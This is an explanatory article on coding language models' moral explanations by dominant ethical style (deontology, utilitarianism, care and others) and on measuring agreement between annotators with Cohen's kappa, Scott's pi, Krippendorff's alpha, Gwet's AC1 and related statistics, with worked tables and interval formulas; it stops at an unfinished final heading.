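# Annotator agreement when moral explanations are coded by their dominant ethical style

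## What it means to give a moral explanation one ethical label

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give reasons when they answer moral questions. A user who asks whether to report a colleague for stealing, for example, will usually get a recommendation with reasons. Researchers used to score mainly the recommendations, but many now study the reasons as well. Because nobody can compare thousands of explanations by eye, they sort them by type, such as appeals to duty or to consequences. The technology press already reports claims about the moral character of particular models. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* covers a benchmark called Philosophy Bench, which ranked xAI's Grok 4.2 as the most consequentialist of the leading models, meaning the most inclined to judge actions by their results.

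A *rationale* is a text in which a person or a model gives reasons for a moral choice. An *annotator* reads rationales and assigns them *codes*, which are categories in an ethical scheme, such as deontology or care ethics. The *codebook* contains the written definitions and rules for assigning codes. These rules often require a *forced choice*, in which the annotator must select exactly one code even if several fit. That code represents the rationale's *dominant style*, its main kind of moral reasoning. A *mixed rationale* is one to which more than one code could reasonably apply.

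Counting the codes gives a model's *moral profile*, the share of its rationales that falls under each code. If a model wrote N rationales and the annotator gave code c to n(c) of them, the share is

P(c) = n(c) / N

If 21 of a model's 60 rationales are coded as deontological, its deontology share is 21/60, or 35%. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) use a similar formula in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. Their annotators could tick several moral principles for one item, so the paper divides each principle's ticks by the total number of ticks. When every rationale gets exactly one code, the two formulas give the same numbers.

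### Six dilemmas and 300 rationales

A small study from June 2025 shows the whole procedure. Hota and Jokinen, in *Conscience conflict?*, put six moral dilemmas to five open-source models: Mistral, LLaMA 3.2, Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. The dilemmas are longer and messier than the one-line questions of most earlier tests:

- A maid of honour learns through her job at a government auditing agency that the groom is an embezzler. A non-disclosure agreement forbids her to tell the bride.
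- An engineer can save more than 50 people on a collapsing bridge, but only by cutting power to a hospital, where three to five patients may die.
- A security monitor must break protocol to stop a drone from attacking a peaceful protester.
- A manager choosing whom to promote discovers an old, concealed mistake by the kinder of two candidates.
- A guard at a quarantine barrier faces a sister and her sick child, whom the rules exclude.
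- A developer notices that a simulated self-driving car hits pedestrians more often when they are elderly or wear clothes associated with low incomes.

Hota and Jokinen gave each dilemma three options, designed to be principled, conformist and avoidant, and hid these labels from the models. Every model had to pick an option and justify it in free text. The researchers ran each dilemma ten times per model, at a moderate randomness setting, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Five models, six dilemmas and ten runs make 300 rationales. An annotator then gave each rationale one of seven codes for what the paper calls its "dominant reasoning style".

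In the coded results, all five models relied on utilitarian reasons in the bridge dilemma. Virtue reasoning was prominent in the promotion dilemma, especially in Mistral's and Phi-4's explanations. Gemma 3 and Phi-4 often used deontology and justice, while Mistral's rationales fell under nearly every code. Hota and Jokinen concluded that none of the models had a consistent ethical orientation, but that conclusion can be only as reliable as the coding.

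### The seven codes

Deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics are long-standing rival theories in moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) distinguishes them with a case in which someone plainly needs help. A utilitarian will point out that helping maximises well-being, a deontologist will cite a moral rule such as doing to others as you would have them do to you, and a virtue ethicist will observe that helping would be charitable or benevolent. All three would help, but they disagree about why helping is right.

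The disagreement is sharper when following a rule would prevent a good outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), the most familiar deontological theories forbid some choices however good their effects. Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism, the family of theories that assess acts solely by their consequences. The encyclopedia's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines utilitarianism as assessment by overall net benefit, where a benefit to one person counts as much as an equal benefit to anyone else.

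Hota and Jokinen add four more codes to these three. The table condenses their definitions.

| Code | What the rationale emphasises | Thinkers they cite |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Duties, rules or obligations that hold regardless of consequences | Kant |
| Utilitarianism | The greatest overall well-being; outcomes justify the choice | Bentham, Mill |
| Virtue ethics | Good character, in traits such as honesty, loyalty or courage | Aristotle |
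| Care ethics | Empathy, compassion and responsibility within relationships | Gilligan, Noddings |
| Justice | Fairness, equality and the correction of bias | Rawls |
| Pragmatism | Feasibility, real-world trade-offs, acceptable compromises and minimising harm | James, Dewey |
| Conflict | Moral uncertainty or unresolved tension between values | Greene, Haidt |

The list mixes different kinds of labels. Utilitarianism is a view about what makes an act right, while conflict is a state any reasoner can be in, including a utilitarian. Pragmatism, on this definition, is closer to a way of deciding than to a theory of right and wrong. A rationale can therefore be both pragmatic and utilitarian, or both conflicted and deontological, without its writer being confused. An annotator who has to choose one label must leave out the other.

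### How the codes compete

Hota and Jokinen publish an example rationale for each code, with a line on why it was given that code. Several of these examples are not clear cases, which is surprising for published illustrations.

Two of the examples concern algorithmic bias. In one, the model objects to putting personal gain above fairness, calls the algorithm's decision fundamentally wrong and concludes that whistleblowing is the only responsible course. The annotator coded it as deontology because of its duty-based language. The other, coded as justice, starts from a "moral and ethical responsibility" to avoid harm or discrimination, warns of real-world consequences and recommends escalating the issue to secure fairness. Few readers would object if the two codes were swapped, because the deontology example names fairness as the value at stake and the justice example opens with an obligation.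 The justice example's warning about consequences also partly supports a utilitarian reading.

The wedding dilemma produced a similar pair. One model wrote that its primary responsibility was to its best friend, that silence would betray her trust and that her well-being came first. The annotator saw loyalty, honesty and courage and chose virtue ethics. Another rationale recommended telling the friend discreetly, because letting her marry into a lie would harm her and because an honest relationship matters more than legal concerns. This one was labeled care ethics for its empathy and commitment to a close relationship. Yet the first rationale also had features the codebook lists under care (responsibility to a friend and concern for her well-being), and the second appealed to honesty, which the codebook lists under virtue.

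The definitions of pragmatism and utilitarianism overlap. Hota and Jokinen include "minimizing harm" in their description of pragmatism. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) describes utilitarianism as the view that an action is right if it maximises well-being or minimises harm, and the prompt in *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) defines it in almost the same terms. An annotator could therefore use these definitions to justify either label for an explanation about minimising harm.

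The published example of pragmatism, which comes from the bridge dilemma, adds to the difficulty. Its main thought is that the powerful people in the hospital have lives just as valuable as those on the bridge. Giving every person equal weight is also a premise of utilitarian calculation. Samway and colleagues, who built a scheme for coding how models reason about whom a self-driving car should spare, list "Egalitarianism" under deontology. An appeal to the equal value of lives could thus be coded as pragmatic, utilitarian or deontological, depending on the codebook.

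Conflict has a different defect, because its definition shifts within the paper. The main table of codes defines it as moral uncertainty, ambiguity or unresolved tension. The account of the coding procedure calls it "Conflict-Avoidant" and adds legal caution and failure to engage with the moral core of the dilemma. But someone who stays silent for fear of a lawsuit may be quite sure of what to do. The published example fits this cautious type, since it calls silence the most responsible decision and mentions the legal risk of breaking the non-disclosure agreement. It also invokes professional integrity, which another annotator could take for a duty or a virtue. A large conflict share in a model's moral profile might therefore reflect either moral uncertainty or avoidance of the moral question.

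One person, trained in normative ethics, coded all 300 rationales, so no one knows how often a second annotator would have chosen differently. Hota and Jokinen acknowledge that using a single annotator introduces subjectivity. They call for several annotators, a procedure for settling disputes and a formal measure such as Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement between two annotators with the agreement expected by chance. They also suggest studying how annotators from different ethical and cultural backgrounds read the same justifications.

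### Several reasons in one text, or one reason with several codes

Rationales become mixed in two ways, which call for different remedies.

The text often contains several reasons. Machidon and colleagues note that a harmful action may also be disrespectful, dishonest or a breach of trust. A full explanation of why such an action is wrong will mention more than one of these. Samway and colleagues write a piece of reasoning R as a list (r₁, r₂, …, rₖ), where each r is a separate moral consideration, such as saving the greatest number or protecting the vulnerable. Their judge model, a language model that codes texts in place of a human annotator, can assign one or more considerations to each text.

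In texts like these, an annotator can at least identify which sentences concern duty and which concern outcomes. Coding is harder when the codebook allows only one label. The dominant reason might be the first, the longest, or the one the conclusion depends on, and these criteria can pick out different sentences. Hota and Jokinen looked for the values that the justification prioritised, but they give no rule for a rationale that prioritises two.

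A single reason is harder to label when several theories share it. Suppose the whole explanation is that one ought to help because the other person is in need. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes how three philosophers treated this idea. For John Stuart Mill, the founding principle of utilitarianism is a demanding principle of helping others. Immanuel Kant rejected this kind of theory but held that everyone has a duty to help others according to their means. David Hume treated benevolence as a class of virtues rooted in goodwill and love. This explanation therefore fits utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, and its wording does not favour any of them.

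Citing a rule is not a reliable sign of deontology either. Rule utilitarians also judge acts by rules, but they choose the rules for the good they do when people accept them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of such rules: don't lie, don't break your promises, pay special attention to the needs of your family and friends. Even philosophers who think that only an act's own consequences make it right or wrong usually recommend deciding by such rules, because people miscalculate, lack information and would stop trusting one another if everyone weighed the benefits of each lie. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that much of what they label consequentialism in their own scheme is only act utilitarianism, the version that assesses each act directly.

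A rationale for the guard at the quarantine barrier might read, "I cannot turn my own sister away." Most annotators would probably label it care ethics, but it could also fit other ethical styles. Many deontologists hold that people have special obligations to their relatives and friends that strangers do not share, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A rule utilitarian could appeal to the family rule, and Hota and Jokinen list loyalty as a trait under virtue.

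Dividing an explanation into parts doesn't help when it gives only one reason, such as a sister's claim. To choose a label, an annotator would need to know why that claim matters, and a justification of three or four sentences seldom explains this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any plausible moral theory addresses rules, consequences and virtues, and theories differ over which of these is fundamental. The annotator can guess which one the writer treats as fundamental, or the codebook can set a convention, such as counting all talk of obligation as deontology. A convention may well improve agreement between annotators, but it can't show which one the writer treats as fundamental if the text doesn't include that information.

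The number of mixed rationales also depends on the list of codes. Samway and colleagues sort 16 considerations into two theories, so they count a text that mixes protection of the vulnerable with fairness as purely deontological. Under Hota and Jokinen's seven codes, the same text could be care or justice. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses five frameworks. It has no code for care, but it has separate codes for whether an action is defensible to everyone it affects and whether it follows rules that benefit all parties. *One Model, Many Morals* includes care and adds moral relativism, the view that moral standards vary with culture and individual. It also records how strongly each framework influences a decision, whereas the other schemes record only which frameworks apply.

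### Coding the reason or coding the choice

Some researchers infer ethical style from the choice instead of the rationale. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026), Barabadi and colleagues gave 12 scenarios that Iranian bilinguals had answered in earlier studies to ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a check, they compared the choices with those of ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the yes-or-no dilemmas, they coded a yes as utilitarian and a no as deontological. ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both refused to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five workers. They also refused to keep the money in a lost wallet, to lie on a résumé and to seek a judge's favor over lunch, and all of these refusals were coded as deontological.

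With this method, two annotators will hardly ever disagree about whether a model answered no, and the results can be compared directly with the human data, which used the same mapping. But the mapping from answers to ethical labels is still uncertain, and agreement statistics don't measure that uncertainty. A utilitarian has good reasons not to steal or lie to employers, and so does anyone who fears being caught. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about character, warning that it would be reckless to credit someone with a virtue based on one act, especially without knowing their reasons.

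The utilitarian label fits the yes answers even less well. Lying on a résumé helps the liar get the job, perhaps at the expense of a better candidate. Under utilitarianism everyone's welfare counts, so there is no particular reason to label a selfish lie utilitarian.

In one of the COVID-19 scenarios, the two methods can produce different labels. A hospital director must decide whether to transfer a gravely ill son to a better-equipped hospital. The transfer would infect nurses, though the disease would not be fatal for them. Claude refused the transfer, citing concern for public health. Barabadi and colleagues call the decision deontological, but an annotator who read the stated reason could just as well have called it consequentialist, since public health is an outcome.

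Explanations with different ethical styles can also support the same choice. In *Conscience Conflict*, the virtue rationale and the care rationale about the wedding both support telling the bride, so coding only the choice would group them together. Samway and colleagues found that models that appealed more often to egalitarianism, a deontological consideration in their scheme, also tended to save the larger group more often, which looks utilitarian.

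A third option is to have the model label its own explanation. *Where Paths Split* (2026) prompts the model for a verdict on someone's behaviour and one sentence of reasoning, which must open by naming either deontology or utilitarianism as the perspective. A model whose reason was loyalty would still have to choose one of these two labels, and the label might not match the reason that follows.

Reading a model's stated reasons remains the most informative of these methods, provided there are some to read. According to The Decoder, the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on Philosophy Bench contained little moral language, which would leave an annotator little to code. In the same report, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the model that shifted most when instructed to reason in a deontological or consequentialist way, so a moral profile taken under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

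### Expressed reasons and causes

Even a perfectly coded rationale shows only the reasons a model expressed, which may differ from the process that produced its choice. People, too, can justify a decision with considerations that played no part in it. Samway and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models did not consistently base their answers on the reasoning they wrote out. Machidon and colleagues therefore speak of "expressed moral grounds", which people can inspect and dispute whether or not they caused the answer. This makes them worth studying, since users read the written explanation and may act on it.

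The ethical style of a model's explanation can depend on whether the model writes it before or after deciding. In a May 2025 study, Samway and colleagues gave 640 versions of the self-driving-car dilemma to models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, among others. Some prompts told the model to reason first and then decide, while others told it to decide first and then explain. The researchers subtracted the share of deontological considerations from the share of consequentialist ones, giving a score between −1 (all deontological) and +1 (all consequentialist). On the same dilemmas, explanations were more consequentialist when the models decided first (an average of 0.230) than when they reasoned first (0.052).

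Models that reasoned before deciding also saved the larger group more often when the two groups differed in size. They scored 0.792 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the larger group, against 0.641 for models that decided first. So the models that gave more consequentialist explanations made less utilitarian choices. The considerations models wrote before deciding correlated more strongly with their choices than those they gave afterwards. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning in advance is the better guide to how a model decides, but they acknowledge that correlation cannot establish cause.

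## How agreement on a single label is measured

A second annotator can check a single annotator's work, such as the coding in Hota and Jokinen's study, by coding the same rationales and counting the matches. But two annotators who barely read the texts will also match some of the time, and statisticians disagree about how many such matches to discount. The same set of codes can look excellent or nearly worthless depending on the number they discount.

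### From percent agreement to agreement coefficients

Percent agreement, A, is the number of rationales to which two annotators gave the same code, divided by the number that both coded. Two annotators who match on 85 of 100 rationales have A = 0.85.

Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons not to compare observed agreement across studies. It rises when a codebook has fewer codes. Annotators who pick at random match half the time with two codes, a third of the time with three and, by the same arithmetic, a seventh of the time with Hota and Jokinen's seven. It also rises when one code is much more common than the rest. If two annotators assign two labels at random, but both use the same label for 95% of the items, their expected agreement is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%. An observed agreement of 90% would therefore be slightly lower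 than the agreement expected by chance.

An agreement coefficient corrects for this. If E is the agreement expected by chance, most coefficients have the form

coefficient = (A − E) / (1 − E)

The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative value. The coefficients differ in how they calculate E because they make different assumptions about how annotators would choose labels without regard to the text.

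For *Cohen's kappa* (1960), the imagined annotators each keep their own habits. If p₁(c) and p₂(c) are the shares of rationales to which the first and second annotator gave code c, then

E = Σ p₁(c) × p₂(c)

where the sum runs over all the codes. For *Scott's pi* (1955), both annotators draw from one shared distribution. With p(c) as the average of their two shares,

E = Σ p(c)²

Kappa and pi are usually close, but they diverge when the annotators favor different codes. Suppose two annotators match on 70 of 100 rationales, 35 for each of two codes. If the 30 mismatches split evenly, kappa and pi are both 0.40. If the first annotator chose deontology and the second utilitarianism in all 30, pi stays at 0.40 while kappa rises to 0.45, because Cohen's formula estimates chance agreement from each annotator's own code frequencies, and that estimate falls when the frequencies differ. This is unhelpful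 in a study of moral profiles, where such a difference between annotators means the result would depend on who did the coding. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi and related coefficients when annotators double-code a sample to check the reliability of a larger set that only one person will code. They credit the detailed argument to Krippendorff (2004), in *Reliability in Content Analysis*.

*Fleiss' kappa* (1971) extends pi to any fixed number of annotators, r. If r(c) of them gave a rationale code c, the agreement on that rationale is the share of annotator pairs that match:

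Σ r(c) × (r(c) − 1) / (r × (r − 1))

When two of three annotators choose care ethics and the third chooses virtue ethics, only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees, so the rationale scores 0.33. A is the mean of these scores. E is again Σ p(c)², where p(c) is now code c's share of all annotators' codes. The name Fleiss' kappa has long misled people, because the coefficient generalises Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa.

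*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D / Dₑ

For unordered codes, D is the observed share of paired codes that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if someone drew two codes at random from all those assigned, without putting the first one back. On large samples with no missing codes, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. Its practical advantage is that it can be calculated even when codes are missing. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four annotators and 12 items, in which 7 of the 48 possible codes are missing. Items with two or three codes still count, but one item drops out because it has only a single code and so nothing to compare it with. The other 40 codes give an alpha of 0.743. This flexibility is a main reason why *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*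 (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure.

When an annotator leaves a rationale uncoded, it is quite possibly because the rationale mixes ethical styles. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated without missing codes, so a team that lets annotators skip hard cases will probably report a higher alpha than a team that requires them to choose one style for every rationale.

*Gwet's AC1* rests on a different idea of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that annotators know the right code for some items and guess on the others, so that only guesses can produce accidental matches. Since nobody can see which codes were guesses, Gwet estimates their frequency from how evenly the codes are spread. Guessing spreads codes evenly, so a lopsided distribution suggests little guessing. With two codes,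 the estimated probability that someone guessed is 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of either code. A guess matches half the time, which makes E = 2p(1 − p). For q codes,

E = Σ p(c) × (1 − p(c)) / (q − 1)

The *prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa*, or PABAK, treats every code as equally likely. With two codes, E is 1/2 and

PABAK = 2A − 1

which is just percent agreement on a different scale. Gwet discusses a more general version called the G-index, with E = 1/q.

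AC1 and the G-index depend on the number of codes in the codebook, including codes that nobody uses. If two annotators match on 85% of rationales and use only two codes, the G-index is 0.70 with a two-code codebook and 0.825 with a seven-code one. Unused codes have no effect on kappa, pi or alpha.

The table gives each measure in the form described above.

| Measure | What chance means | Annotators | Missing codes |
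|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | No correction | Two | Drop the rationale |
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator keeps their own shares of codes | Two | Drop the rationale |
| Scott's pi | Both annotators share one distribution | Two | Drop the rationale |
| Fleiss' kappa | All annotators share one distribution | Any fixed number | Every rationale needs the same number of codes |
| Krippendorff's alpha | As for Fleiss, with a correction for small samples | Any number | Allowed |
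| Gwet's AC1 | Only guesses match by chance | Any fixed number | Every rationale needs the same number of codes |
| PABAK | Every code is equally likely | Two | Drop the rationale |

### Two tables with 85 matches each

Suppose two annotators code 100 rationales as deontological or utilitarian. In a balanced set, both kinds of reasoning are about equally common:

| Balanced set | Annotator 2: deontological | Annotator 2: utilitarian | Total |
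|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: deontological | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Annotator 1: utilitarian | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

In a skewed set, most of the rationales are deontological:

| Skewed set | Annotator 2: deontological | Annotator 2: utilitarian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1: deontological | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| Annotator 1: utilitarian | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

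The annotators match 85 times in each set, and their mismatches are split the same way. For the balanced set, the agreement expected by chance is E = 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.50, so Cohen's kappa is 0.35/0.50, or 0.70. For the skewed set, E = 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.78, so kappa is 0.07/0.22, or 0.32.

| Coefficient | E, balanced | Value, balanced | E, skewed | Value, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
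| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Scott's pi (equals Fleiss' kappa here) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| PABAK | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The choice of coefficient makes no difference on the balanced set. On the skewed set, two annotators who assigned labels at random in their usual proportions would match on 78 of 100 rationales. The real annotators matched on 85, which is 7 of the 22 possible matches beyond chance. Under Gwet's formula, the same skew implies that the annotators seldom guessed, so expected chance agreement is only 22 of the 100 rationales.

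Two simple indices separate the possible causes. Red Owl (2013), a contributor to a forum for users of the statistics program Stata, gives their formulas. The prevalence index (PI) is the difference between the two kinds of match, divided by the number of items. The bias index (BI) is the same calculation for the two kinds of mismatch. BI is −0.05 in both sets, but PI is 0.05 in the balanced set and 0.75 in the skewed one. With two codes, some algebra gives

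kappa = (PABAK − PI² + BI²) / (1 − PI² + BI²)

For the skewed set this is 0.14/0.44, again 0.32. The whole drop in kappa comes from prevalence.

Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) warn in *Beyond kappa* that the same annotators can get different kappas in different populations. This matters for moral dilemmas because some attract mostly one kind of reason, as the collapsing bridge did with all five of Hota and Jokinen's models. If one dilemma produces the skewed table and another produces its mirror image, with utilitarian reasons dominant, kappa is 0.32 for each. Pooling the 200 rationales raises kappa to 0.70, because the annotators now get credit for noticing that the two dilemmas attract different reasons. A pooled kappa can therefore hide that annotators struggle to tell rationales apart within any one dilemma.

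### Whether the low kappa is a flaw

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, and many statisticians have since treated it as a defect. In an extreme example from Gwet, two annotators label 125 items. They both say "present" for 118, disagree on 7, and never both say "absent". They agree on 94.4% of the items, yet Scott's pi is −0.03.

Gwet also ran simulations in which 95% of the items belonged to one category and two annotators each guessed 5% of the time. Across 500 samples for each sample size, kappa was on average 32% to 39% below the true reliability, while AC1 was within 1% of it.

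This supports AC1 if annotators behave like the simulated ones, who are always right unless they are guessing. But annotators of mixed rationales may disagree without guessing. One can confidently read the maid of honour's loyalty as virtue while another just as confidently reads it as care. Gwet's estimate of guessing is also odd when codes are evenly spread. On the balanced set, it implies that for more than 99% of the rationales, at least one annotator guessed, which is hard to reconcile with 85 matches. Gwet acknowledges that AC1 is most biased when the two categories are about equally common.

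*Assumptions behind intercoder reliability indices* (Zhao, Liu and Deng, 2013) listed 13 paradoxes in measures of intercoder reliability. Krippendorff wrote a reply defending the low values these measures can give. In the disputed example, two doctors test 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each doctor finds one case, but in different people, so they agree on 998 results but not on who is ill. Kappa, pi and alpha all come out just below zero. Krippendorff thought this was right, because nobody should trust a doctor who treats patients on the basis of such a test.

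Gwet (2013), in *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, called this argument demagogic and made two objections. The first was that an agreement coefficient should measure agreement, and that finding out whether a test can detect a rare condition requires a different study. The second was that the coefficients also stay low when the disease is common and each doctor finds just one healthy person, even though both doctors then diagnose the same 998 people. Gwet concluded that the low values have little to do with the quality of the test.

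The reversed example is less damaging than Gwet suggests. Those doctors never agree on who is healthy, so there is still no evidence that their test can tell the two groups apart. Artstein and Poesio argue more generally that reliability requires an ability to distinguish categories, and that indiscriminate labelling also produces high agreement when one category is very common. They show that with a rare code, kappa and pi are close to the share of one annotator's rare codes that the other annotator confirms. In the skewed set, the two annotators used the utilitarian code 25 times in total, and 10 of those uses belong to matching pairs, a share of 0.40. Pi is that share minus a correction of about 0.09.

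Which reading is right depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that the rationales are mostly deontological, 85% agreement is good support, and a kappa of 0.32 is little cause for concern. But the low kappa is a reason for caution about any further claim, such as how many rationales are utilitarian or which dilemmas produce them. Studies of moral profiles usually make claims about every code, including rare ones, so Krippendorff's position fits them better.

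A low value can also mean that the sample contains too little information to judge reliability. Krippendorff has proposed supplementing alpha with measures of this information, similar to the power of a statistical test. The skewed set has only five shared utilitarian rationales, so it provides very little information about the reliability of that code. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) describes growing complaints about kappa and alpha since 2013 and cites a comparison in which 20 indices gave significantly different results on the same data.

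### When some mismatches matter less

All of these coefficients, as defined so far, treat every mismatch as equally serious. Cohen introduced a weighted version of kappa in 1968:

weighted kappa = 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × expected share)

The sums run over all pairs of codes, and the weight w is 0 for a match and larger for worse mismatches. Weights suit an ordered scale such as mild, moderate and severe, where mild is further from severe than from moderate.

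Ethical codes have no natural order. Care ethics does not lie between deontology and utilitarianism. If a researcher numbered seven codes from 1 to 7 and applied ordinary linear weights, the result would depend on the order of the list, because a disagreement between codes 2 and 3 would count as smaller than one between codes 2 and 7.

Weights can still be justified if they reflect how serious each confusion is for the study's purpose. In a psychiatric example from Banerjee and colleagues, a clinician may think it worse to confuse neurosis with psychosis than with a personality disorder, though the three do not lie on a scale. Samway and colleagues' scheme, which groups 16 moral considerations under two theories, could be weighted in a similar way. If the conclusions concern only the two theories, confusing two deontological considerations matters less than mistaking a deontological one for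 a consequentialist one.

A researcher who weights disagreements should fix the weights before anyone codes the data and report the unweighted coefficient too. Artstein and Poesio warn that different weightings give different values for the same annotations, which makes the results harder to interpret. Coefficients for response sets have the same problem, since they often use weights for partial overlap.

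### Agreement on each code

An overall coefficient can conceal one bad code among several good ones. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for positive and negative decisions, and the same calculation works for any code c:

agreement on c = 2 × n(c, c) / (n₁(c) + n₂(c))

Here n(c, c) is the number of rationales to which both annotators gave code c, and n₁(c) and n₂(c) are the numbers to which each annotator gave it. In the balanced set, the result is 0.86 for deontology and 0.84 for utilitarianism. In the skewed set, it is 0.91 for deontology and 0.40 for utilitarianism. These last two figures show which code has low agreement, so a reader who has them hardly needs to settle the argument over kappa.

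A confusion table, which counts every combination of the two annotators' codes, also shows which categories they confuse. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances from dialogues into statements, information requests and checks. The annotators agree on 88, and kappa is 0.80. Agreement on the separate categories, calculated from the example's table, is 0.94 for statements, 0.84 for information requests and 0.77 for checks. The first annotator called all 12 of the mismatched utterances information requests, while the second called six of them statements and six checks. The annotators need a clearer definition of an information request, since telling them both to be more careful would probably achieve little.

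With seven ethical codes, there are 21 pairs that annotators could confuse. If most mismatches were between virtue and care, as Hota and Jokinen's two wedding rationales suggest they might be, the codebook would need a rule for separating those two codes. Mismatches spread across all 21 pairs would suggest a more general problem, perhaps with training or with the forced choice.

### The usual cut-offs

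Researchers like to attach a word to their coefficient, and most take it from Landis and Koch's 1977 scale. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* sets that scale beside Altman's adaptation of it:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | – |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Poor |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Good |
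| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Very good |

No study established these boundaries. Banerjee and colleagues note that Landis and Koch called them "clearly arbitrary" when proposing them, yet the boundaries became standards. Banerjee and colleagues offer a different rule of thumb, in which values above about 0.75 are excellent and those below about 0.40 are poor. The skewed set's kappa of 0.32 is therefore "fair" under the Landis and Koch labels and "poor" under the other rule. Its AC1 of 0.81 would be "almost perfect" under the Landis and Koch labels, although they proposed those labels for kappa.

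Content analysts, who code texts systematically to draw conclusions from them, usually follow Krippendorff in relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, drawing only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discarding anything lower. These limits are stricter but not much better founded. Artstein and Poesio call choosing an adequate level little more than a black art, and they report that Krippendorff first offered the lower limit very cautiously and later called even 0.80 "a pretty low standard".

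Reidsma and Carletta (2008) tested the 0.80 limit for data used to train machine-learning systems, and their results suggest that no single threshold works in every case. According to Artstein and Poesio's summary, systems in the simulations could learn from very noisy codes if the disagreements had no pattern, but had difficulty with highly reliable codes if the disagreements did have one. Moral profiles can have a similar problem, because random mismatches partly cancel out in the totals but a consistent bias towards one style does not. A sensible threshold therefore depends on the conclusion researchers want to draw, and they should choose it before they see the coefficient.

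### Intervals and sample size

A coefficient from a handful of rationales can be badly off by luck alone, so it needs an interval. For percent agreement, the Wilson interval works well even in small samples. With n rationales and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

centre = (A + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z × √(A(1 − A)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

Suppose two annotators match on 7 of 8 rationales, so that A = 0.875. The Wilson interval has a centre of 0.753 and a half-width of 0.224, so it runs from about 0.53 to 0.98. Those 7 matches are compatible with annotators who nearly always agree and with annotators who agree little more than half the time. The more familiar formula, A ± z√(A(1 − A)/n), would give an interval from 0.65 to 1.10, but agreement cannot exceed 1. With 85 matches in 100, the Wilson interval narrows to between 0.77 and 0.91.

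Kappa needs its own confidence interval because E is also an estimate. The large-sample formula of Fleiss and colleagues, which Gwet reproduces, gives 0.56 to 0.84 for the balanced set. This interval covers parts of three Landis and Koch bands and runs from below Krippendorff's lower limit to above his upper one. For the skewed set, the interval is 0.06 to 0.58. The formula is unreliable for small samples. In one of Gwet's simulations, with 20 items and a very common category, it gave a variance for kappa about a fifth of the true value, which would make the interval far too narrow. For alpha, Krippendorff recommends bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the coded items with replacement, recalculating alpha for each, and taking the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

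These methods treat the rationales as independent, which they often are not. Banerjee and colleagues discuss studies in which two doctors examine both eyes of each patient. Because a patient's two eyes tend to be alike, treating them as separate patients can make the confidence interval too narrow. Hota and Jokinen's data have the same structure, with ten runs for each combination of model and dilemma. If the ten answers resemble one another, the sample holds much less information than 300 independent answers would. A bootstrap should then resample whole combinations, or whole dilemmas if the aim is to generalise to new ones.

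The number of rationales needed depends mainly on the rarest code. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's advice that each category should occur often enough to produce at least five matches by chance. If a code's share is p, chance produces about n × p² matches among n rationales, so n must be at least 5/p². A code with a 50% share requires 20 rationales, while the utilitarian code in the skewed set, with an average share of 12.5%, requires 320. For weighted kappa, Banerjee and colleagues report that setting confidence limits requires at least 16 times the square of the number of codes, or 784 items for seven codes.

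### What a single-label study should report

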